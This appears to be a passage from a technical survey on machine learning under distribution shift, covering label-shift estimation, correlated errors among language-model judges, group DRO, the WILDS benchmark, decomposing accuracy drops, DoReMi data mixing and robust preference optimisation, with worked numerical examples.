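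They tested the method on handwritten digits. To make the assumption true, they built each image from three different images of the same digit, taking every third pixel from each. They trained a model on 10,000 images and then changed each pixel's brightness according to its distance from the centre, at strengths from 0 (as in training) to 10. The method used 10,000 unlabelled images to estimate the loss accurately across this range, including a rise that they could not have detected with an ordinary validation set.

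The same equations can also be used to retrain a model, by choosing the parameters with the smallest estimated loss. The retrained model did worse than the original under weak distortion but much better under strong distortion, where it performed almost as well as a model trained with labels from the distorted images. Retraining also generally worked when it started from a model trained on only 300 labelled images, but the results varied more.

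These experiments show that the estimator works when the assumption holds, but real data may not have three independent views. For example, an unusual way of writing a 4 can make all parts of the image atypical together. Steinhardt and Liang can allow for this if the views are independent given both the digit and the writing style, and the scores distinguish the styles. They left open how much dependence the method tolerates, and whether two views could at least give an upper bound on the loss.

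### New label frequencies from old error rates

Under label shift, a single classifier is enough. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, start from the fact that if $p(x|y)$ stays the same, so does the probability of each prediction given the true label. The designer can measure these probabilities on labelled training data that the classifier has not seen. They form the *confusion matrix*. The frequency of a prediction $\hat y$ in deployment is then

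$$p^*(\hat y = i) = \sum_j p_0(\hat y = i \mid y = j)\; p^*(y = j),$$

and solving these equations gives the new label frequencies.

Suppose a model flags 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of the others. In training, 5% of patients had pneumonia, so the model flagged 13.5% of all patients. In deployment it flags 24%. If $q$ is the new frequency of pneumonia, then $0.24 = 0.8q + 0.1(1-q)$, so $q = 0.14/0.7 = 20\%$. The model misses a fifth of the patients with pneumonia and wrongly flags a tenth of the rest, so its error rate is 12%. The designer can also retrain the model, giving each training case with pneumonia a weight of $0.20/0.05 = 4$ and every other case 0.84.

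The classifier can be inaccurate or biased, as long as its predictions depend on the label, but the estimate is noisy if that dependence is weak. With 1,000 deployment cases, the standard error of $q$ is about 2 percentage points in this example, but it would be 28 points for a model that flags 30% of patients with pneumonia and 25% of the others.

The method fails when the appearance of a class changes. Suppose that 20% of patients have pneumonia, but a new strain is harder to see and the model flags only half of them. It then flags 18% of all patients. The formula gives a frequency of 11% and an error rate of 11%, while the true error rate is 18%, so the estimated error has fallen even though the model has become worse. A new scanner can cause the opposite mistake. If the frequency of pneumonia is still 5% but the model now flags 21% of healthy patients, it flags 24% overall, and the formula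 gives a frequency of about 20%.

Any flagged share between 10% and 80% fits some frequency of pneumonia, so the designer can rarely detect such a failure from the share alone. Lipton and colleagues suggest reweighting the training data to the estimated frequencies and testing whether the inputs now resemble those in deployment. This test could detect the scanner. It would miss the new strain if the X-rays of the additional missed patients looked just like those of healthy people, because the inputs would still be a mixture of the same two kinds of X-ray as before.

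In tests on images of digits and everyday objects, the method estimated the new frequencies accurately and improved predictions. With more data, its estimates also improved faster than those of an older method, which could handle only about 8,000 examples. But Lipton and colleagues created the shifts by resampling existing classes, so the appearance of a class never changed.

### When classifiers share mistakes

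Return to the three classifiers with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, and suppose that the first two learned from the same flawed data. Independent errors would make both wrong on 2% of cases. If they are both wrong on 5%, a correlation of 0.25 between their errors, they agree on 80% of cases instead of 74%. The formula then gives

$$c_1^2 = \frac{0.60 \cdot 0.32}{0.24} = 0.80,$$

and accuracies of 95%, 84% and 68%. The estimated error of the best classifier is about half the true one, and the classifier that made its own mistakes looks slightly worse than it is.

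The three agreement rates can't reveal the problem, because three equations with three unknowns leave no spare condition to check. A fourth classifier would help, because it gives six agreement rates for four accuracies, and a pair with shared errors would then agree more often than the model allows. But if *all* classifiers share errors to the same degree, adding more doesn't help. For example, if each has an error rate of 32% and the errors of every pair have a correlation of 0.39, each pair agrees on 73% of cases, the same as independent classifiers with an error rate of 16%.

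### Language models do not err independently

Those last figures are close to what Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured for language models. Developers often use these models, alone or in panels, to judge other models' answers because human labels are expensive. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, not the 99.99% that independence would imply. By a standard formula, the panel carried as much information as $9/(1 + 8 \cdot 0.39) = 2.2$ independent votes.

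Kohli treated the majority opinion of 100 human annotators as the truth, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. Ambiguity is probably not the main explanation, since differences between items in how much humans disagreed accounted for only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges (14% in a finer analysis). Dawid and Skene's method and weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap.

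Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on the first set and 42% on the second, compared with 33% and 13% for random choice. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found 87% agreement of this kind on its questions. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% there, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

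Better models may not solve this. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even if they came from different companies. Mixing model families helps less than one might hope, for a reason that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, make explicit. If two models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the share of false claims that both accept is

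$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two models each accept 20% of false claims, reducing the correlation $\rho$ between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share of false claims that both accept only from 9.8% to 8.2%. Gorbett and colleagues found these average correlations within and between model families, respectively, when they used simple classifiers to read the models' internal activations. The measured share was 9.8% within families and 8.9% between them. With another type of classifier, it was 8.4% within families and 8.9% between them.

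A designer who knew the correlation could correct for it, but the pattern of shared failure differs between tasks. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 17 models tested failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems. For each of 130 graduate-level science questions, at least one of 52 models was right. The paper also notes that correlations between pairs of models cannot determine how often all models fail together. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) represents the dependence among judges explicitly, so it assumes a form for that dependence instead of assuming independence.

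Agreement between models can still show which tasks are harder. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) had three models infer people's ethnicity from their names in eight settings. Across settings, the models' agreement had a correlation of 0.94 with their accuracy. *CoEval* (2026) ranked thirteen models without labels, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the true one. These results are possible even though the models' errors are not independent. If errors overlap to a similar degree everywhere, the estimated accuracies are all too high, but their order can still be right.

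The order can also be wrong when something leads all models to the same mistake on one task. In *NepPlural* (2026), three models assigned a persona, such as "pro-migration", to comments by Nepali speakers. Their labels agreed with each other but scored only 0.32 to 0.39 against human labels, compared with 0.80 for a person. Many comments expressed no persona, and the instructions did not allow that answer. Once the models could abstain, they did about as well as a native speaker. Because the shared error came from the instructions, a fourth model with the same instructions would probably not have revealed it.

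### What remains without independence

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, use the votes of a panel of models to bound the share of cases with a positive true label, such as the share of answers that are correct. They let the models' errors depend on each other in any way. Without further assumptions, the bounds are 0 and 100%, however many models vote. The bounds stay the same even if we assume that correct answers receive at least as many positive votes as wrong ones, because votes unrelated to the truth can also satisfy this assumption.

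Contradictions can reveal some of a model's errors without labels. Gorbett and colleagues give models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. Suppose that two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of these they also both accept the true claim. Those 6 pairs show that the shared error rate is at least 6%, whatever the dependence between the models. Without labels, the other 4 look like correct answers. The lower bound is therefore least informative about models that are wrong without contradicting themselves, and a low value is no evidence that a model is accurate.

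Useful upper and lower bounds require some knowledge of the judges' error rates. Suppose a judge marks 70% of a model's answers as correct. This raw share is generally a biased estimate of the model's accuracy (*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, 2025). If the judge accepts exactly 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, the label-shift equation gives an accuracy of $0.5/0.7 = 71\%$. If we know only that it accepts *at least* 90% of correct answers and *at most* 20% of wrong ones, the bounds of Chen, Rambachan and Tamer are 62.5% and 77.8%. With several judges, it helps to record each judge's vote rather than only the vote count. In Chen, Rambachan and Tamer's application to toxic comments, this made the bounds about half as wide.

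The judge's error rates have to come from labelled cases, and they may not carry over to a new model. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. Its rate of accepting wrong answers therefore depends on which model wrote them. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for judges that read records of an agent's actions. The pneumonia model has the same problem with the new strain, because there too the appearance of a class has changed.

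The reference labels can share the judges' errors. Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, proposes a way to estimate how much they do, assuming that a single common factor causes the overlap. Both real panels in the study, one of human raters and one of language models, failed a preliminary check of that assumption. The method would also miss a bias that affects all judges and reference labels equally, because it treats such a bias as quality.

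*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* recommends auditing a random sample of the new cases. If reliable people label 200 randomly chosen answers, they can estimate an accuracy of 70% to within about 6 percentage points, whatever errors the judges share.

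## Tests on neural networks and language models

Researchers can also use labelled data from deployment to check whether robust training helped. They have done this for image networks, tabular data and language models, mainly with ambiguity sets built from known groups or a statistical distance.

### Leaving only the mix of groups open

A designer may know which kinds of case will occur in deployment but not how common each will be. *Group DRO* assumes that the distribution within each group stays the same and leaves only the groups' shares open, so its ambiguity set contains every mixture of the groups. An average of several losses can't exceed the largest of them. The worst-case risk is therefore the expected loss in the worst group, and training solves

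$$\min_\theta\, \max_g\, E_{p_g}[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $p_g$ for the distribution within group $g$. If a classifier has an error rate of 2% in one group and 32% in another, its worst-case error rate is 32%. The designer doesn't have to choose a radius.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed a practical algorithm for large networks. It keeps a weight for each group. At each step it draws an example, multiplies the weight of that example's group by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the example's loss and $\eta$ is a small step size, and rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. It then adjusts the network in proportion to the group's weight. If two groups start with equal weights and their losses stay at 0.2 and 1.2, then with $\eta = 0.1$ the second group's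 weight rises to 52.5% after one example from each group and to 88% after twenty from each. In practice the second group's loss falls as training gives it more weight. Training takes less than 5% longer than usual.

They tested the algorithm on three datasets with misleading cues. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to compare two sentences, as in Kohli's test of language models, and words such as "never" are a misleading sign that the sentences contradict each other. Each combination of label and cue forms a group.

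### Why a perfect fit defeats the worst case

At first, group DRO hardly helped. Large networks can fit almost every training example, which brings the loss close to zero in every group, so a network that minimises the average loss also minimises the largest group loss. On CelebA, group DRO and average-loss minimisation both classified at least 99.9% of the worst group's training images correctly, but only 41.1% of its test images.

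Sagawa and colleagues therefore kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, either by stopping training early or by adding a strong penalty on large parameters, 10,000 times the usual size for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA. A network that cannot fit every example makes some errors, and ordinary training concentrates them in the rare groups. With the strong penalty on CelebA, ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 40.4% on training images and 37.8% on test images, while group DRO had 93.4% and 86.7%. Early stopping also helped on the language task, but the penalty did not.

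Small groups still overfit more than large ones. Sagawa and colleagues allowed for this by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a tuned constant. On Waterbirds this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

The table shows each method's worst-group test accuracy after tuning. The middle column gives results for a simpler remedy, which draws training examples from every group equally often.

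| Dataset | Ordinary training | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points compared with ordinary training, a small loss relative to these gains. On the two image datasets, equal sampling achieved more than 85% of the improvement without any worst-case optimisation, so most of the benefit there came from knowing the groups. But group labels are often missing, and group DRO needs one for every training and validation example, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out.

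Researchers still use the method when the data come with groups. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) groups patients by which medical tests they received, since the mix of tests may change with clinical practice. *STaR-DRO* (2026) applies a variant to a 3-billion-parameter language model, and its results differed little across several ways of grouping the annotations.

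### New hospitals are not mixtures of old ones

The shifts in Waterbirds are artificial. For *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, such as when a tumour detector is used at a new hospital. They selected datasets in which the shift clearly reduced performance, so the benchmark cannot show how often shifts reduce performance in general.

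Accuracy may also fall because the new cases are harder for any model. For example, wheat heads are harder to detect in dense fields. Koh and colleagues therefore compared two models on the same deployment data where they could. One of the two had also been trained on examples from deployment. It scored 63.3% on wheat and the other model scored 49.6%, so the difference is not due to harder images.

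The next table compares ordinary training with group DRO on five of the datasets. The figures for land use and comments are accuracies in the worst region or group.

| Task | What changes | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue images | Hospital | 70.3% | 68.4% |
| Genetic changes in cell images | Experimental batch | 29.9% | 23.0% |
| Wheat heads in photographs | Place and time | 51.2% | 47.9% |
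| Land use in satellite images | Year and mix of regions | 32.3% | 30.8% |
| Toxic online comments | Mix of demographic groups | 56.0% | 70.0% |

Group DRO scored below ordinary training on nine of the ten datasets, although the gap on the tumour dataset is smaller than the variation between training runs. The exception is the toxic comments dataset, the only one where the shift is purely in the mix of known groups. The distribution of data from a new hospital is generally not a mixture of the distributions from the old ones, so it lies outside the ambiguity set and the worst-case guarantee does not apply. Invariant risk minimisation, which is meant for new environments, scored below ordinary training on eight of the nine datasets where Koh and colleagues tried it.

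They also tested CORAL, a moment-based method that penalises differences between training groups in the means and covariances of the network's features. CORAL scored higher than ordinary training on photographs from wildlife cameras and on toxic comments, but the gain on comments came from sampling the minority groups more often. CORAL has no ambiguity set and does not minimise a worst case, so these results do not show how an ambiguity set defined by moments would perform. The minimax classifiers that Bondugula and colleagues trained on image networks have such a set, but its bands were too narrow to give credible protection against shift.

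### Splitting a fall in accuracy into two parts

A method that protects against new inputs may not help if the relation between inputs and labels has changed. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) introduced a way to measure how much each change contributes to a fall in performance. It requires labelled deployment data, but only enough to evaluate a model, which is usually much less than is needed to train one.

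The relation can be compared only at inputs that occur both in training and in deployment. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution of inputs,

$$s(x) \propto \frac{p_0(x)\,p^*(x)}{p_0(x) + p^*(x)},$$

which is large where both distributions are. Let $L_0(x)$ be the model's average loss at input $x$ under the training relation and $L^*(x)$ its average loss under the deployment relation. The rise in expected loss is then

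$$\left(E_s[L_0] - E_{p_0}[L_0]\right) + E_s[L^* - L_0] + \left(E_{p^*}[L^*] - E_s[L^*]\right).$$

The first and last terms change only the inputs, and the middle term changes only the relation.

Suppose that 80% of patients are young in training and 20% in deployment. The model's error rate is 5% for young and 20% for old patients under the training relation, and 10% and 25% under the deployment relation. The overall error rate therefore rises from 8% to 22%. In the shared distribution, half of the patients are young, which gives error rates of 12.5% under the training relation and 17.5% under the deployment relation. Of the 14-percentage-point rise, 4.5 points come from the change in inputs between training and the shared distribution, 5 from the change in the relation, and 4.5 from the change in inputs between the shared distribution and deployment.

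With many inputs, the analyst can't list every kind of case, so they train a second classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs. If the two samples are equally large, each training case gets a weight equal to the estimated probability that it came from deployment, and each deployment case gets the probability that it came from training. These weights lie between 0 and 1, so no case can get an enormous weight, as it can in ordinary importance weighting.

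Cai and colleagues tested the method on census data where they knew the cause of the shift. They trained a model in West Virginia to predict employment without data on education. It was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. The method attributed much of the fall to a change in the relation between the inputs and employment, and adding education to the inputs raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. A second model was trained mostly on people aged 25 or under. The method attributed its lower accuracy in the general population mainly to a change in the distribution of the inputs, and reweighting the training data raised accuracy in that population from 69% to 80%.

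They also used it to explain why a popular method failed on the satellite images from WILDS. The method trains a network so that its features look the same in the training and deployment data. This reduced the loss due to changed features, but the loss due to a changed relation between features and labels grew, and the network did no better than one with ordinary training.

If the relation changes at inputs that rarely occur in training, the effect falls in the last term of the split, and the method counts it as a change of inputs. When the two distributions barely overlap, the method may therefore understate how much the relation has changed.

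### Robust methods on tabular data

Liu and colleagues used this method in WhyShift, the benchmark on which they found that a changed relation was the main cause of most large falls in accuracy in their tabular data. The paper gives this share as both 87% and 80% without explaining the difference, but either figure supports the conclusion. In 70% of the pairs with large falls, the changed relation accounted for over 60% of the fall.

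The benchmark compared 22 methods, including group DRO and methods that use a divergence ball, with 200 settings for each method on each pair of distributions. The robust methods were competitive on three of seven selected shifts and did worse on the other four, and their results depended heavily on the settings. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings using labelled deployment data, the robust methods improved markedly, but ordinary tree ensembles (models that combine many decision trees) also improved. This suggests that a good ambiguity set may exist but that training data alone cannot identify it.

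The comparison isn't entirely fair to robust optimisation, because the robust methods trained a small neural network, while many of their competitors used tree ensembles, which tend to do better on tabular data. Still, in a 2025 revision of the study covering 172 pairs and 45 methods, Liu and colleagues similarly found the robust methods no better than ordinary ones.

Collecting the right data was more promising. Liu and colleagues searched for the people for whom the relation differed most between California and Puerto Rico, who included college-educated people in business and education jobs. Adding 250 labelled cases from this group improved accuracy more than adding 250 random cases from Puerto Rico. But such remedies can be specific to one place. The variable for English-language ability helped a lot in Puerto Rico but made no significant difference in South Dakota.

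### Choosing pretraining text by excess loss

Language models learn from a mixture of sources, called domains, such as web pages, books and code. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) uses group DRO to choose the proportions, with an ambiguity set that contains every mixture of the domains. It minimises the worst *excess loss*, the amount by which a model's loss exceeds that of a reference model. Some text is unpredictable for any model, and ordinary group DRO would put most of its weight on such text.

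Suppose a model's loss is 3.1 on legal text and 1.2 on code, and the reference model's losses are 3.0 and 1.0. Group DRO would give more weight to legal text because its loss is higher, while DoReMi gives more to code because the gap to the reference model is larger (0.2 compared with 0.1). This makes DoReMi closer to minimax regret than to the max-min rule, with the reference model's loss used as an estimate of the best achievable loss.

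DoReMi trains a small reference model, then trains a second small model with group DRO on the excess losses. It averages the domain weights over the second training run, discards the second model and uses the averaged weights to train a large model in the ordinary way. Xie and colleagues used small models with 280 million parameters and a large model with 8 billion. Finding the weights took 8% of the computation needed to train the large model.

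The baseline for The Pile, a public dataset with 22 domains, was a model trained on the dataset's default proportions, which its creators had chosen by judgement. DoReMi raised the share of general web text from 11% to 61% and cut that of medical papers from PubMed Central from 11% to 0.5%. The model trained on the new proportions had an average accuracy 6.5 percentage points higher than the baseline on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks, and it reached the baseline's final accuracy with 2.6 times fewer training steps. It also predicted text better in all 22 domains, including those whose shares had been reduced.

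The gain over equal proportions is less clear. Xie and colleagues used equal proportions as the baseline on a second dataset, with eight domains, and the first round of DoReMi gave about the same accuracy. A second round matched the accuracy of proportions tuned on the test tasks. On The Pile, a small model with 1 billion parameters produced quite different weights from one with 280 million, so the procedure does not find a single best mixture.

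Later tests by other groups have had mixed results. In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of domains. No existing method, including DoReMi, consistently predicted test text better on average than mixing the domains in equal proportions. They showed that DoReMi implicitly assumes that training on one domain lowers the loss only on that domain, whereas it can also lower the loss on others. However, they judged the methods by the average over domains, while DoReMi aims to improve the worst one.

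*Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models* (2026) reports average accuracies for GPT-2 Medium, a small model, of 35.4% with equal proportions, 36.5% with DoReMi and 37.2% with a simpler method based on current losses. In *DataFlex*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found small gains over default proportions with models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but accuracy on their knowledge test was close to the 25% expected from guessing. In *HERMES* (2026), DoReMi did worse than equal proportions. One suggested reason is that it favoured text with high loss and little useful content, such as badly scanned documents.

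Much of the 6.5-point gain therefore seems to be due to a weak baseline. The models in these later tests were small by 2026 standards, so it remains unclear whether the method helps at the largest scale.

Excess loss has given a clearer benefit in robotics, where the worst domain matters in itself. *ProMix* (2026) mixes training data from different sources for robots that learn by imitation. It raised average success from 68.4% with equal proportions to 76.2%, and success in the worst domain from 51.4% to 68.5%. A version without the reference model did worse because it gave too much weight to the noisiest data. The full method's average success was only 1.4 points higher than that of an earlier method for choosing robot data.

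### Preference training with doubtful labels

After pretraining, developers often adjust a language model using human preferences between pairs of answers. In *direct preference optimisation*, the model's implied probability that answer $a$ is better than answer $b$ is

$$\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} - \log\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\right]\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the model's probability of giving an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that of a fixed reference model, $\beta$ a constant, and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. Training makes the observed preferences probable.

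The survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a robust version of learning from preference data, in which the ambiguity set is a divergence ball or a Wasserstein ball around the data. This is meant to protect against changes in users, languages or periods. The survey warns that caution can make the model less useful on average and that distances between texts may not match what people consider similar.

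*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a narrower ambiguity set. It keeps the prompts and answers fixed and lets only the ranking of the answers differ from the observed one, within a limit on total variation. For example, suppose there are two answers and the limit is 10%. If the model gives the observed preference a probability of 90%, the ordinary loss is 0.11 and the loss for the opposite preference is 2.30. The worst case puts 10% of the weight on the opposite preference, for a loss of 0.33. At a probability of 99%, the worst-case loss rises to 0.47, so training no longer favours near-certainty about a label that may be wrong.

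Eight answers have 40,320 possible rankings, but the worst one orders the answers from the model's lowest score to its highest. Finding it therefore takes little enough computation for the method to be used on language models. In experiments, the method largely preserved the performance of ordinary training when labels were clean and improved on it when they were noisy. The ambiguity set covers scattered labelling errors but not new kinds of prompt, and it offers little protection if most annotators share the same wrong preference.

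### Broader data as a rival explanation

Much of the robustness of large models may come from their training data. The best-known case is CLIP, an image model that OpenAI trained in 2021 on 400 million captioned images from the web. It kept its accuracy on unusual images far better than earlier models. Alex Fang and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the main cause was the diversity of the training images, and that the captions and the training objective contributed little.

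The WILDS results are consistent with this. Adding deployment examples to the training data raised accuracy by 10 to 16 percentage points on the cell image, wheat and land use datasets, while group DRO lowered it on all three. DoReMi's gain on The Pile may partly have the same cause, since DoReMi shifted most of the weight to varied web text.

Larger models could also help if accuracy after a shift rises with ordinary accuracy, as researchers have observed on many image benchmarks. But Liu and colleagues found that this pattern depends on the kind of shift. Differences in training accuracy explained 84% of the variation in deployment accuracy between models when only the age mix changed, but only 19% for the move from California to Puerto Rico, where the relation between inputs and outcome changed.

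The ability to fit more data is not enough either. The networks in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments could fit practically all the training images but misclassified most of the blond men in the CelebA test set.

For images and text, broad data seem the better explanation of the robustness seen so far, because the input usually determines the label and more varied data leave fewer inputs that are new to the model. This reasoning is much weaker for tables with missing variables, since even unlimited data from California would not show how incomes in Puerto Rico depend on a variable that nobody recorded.
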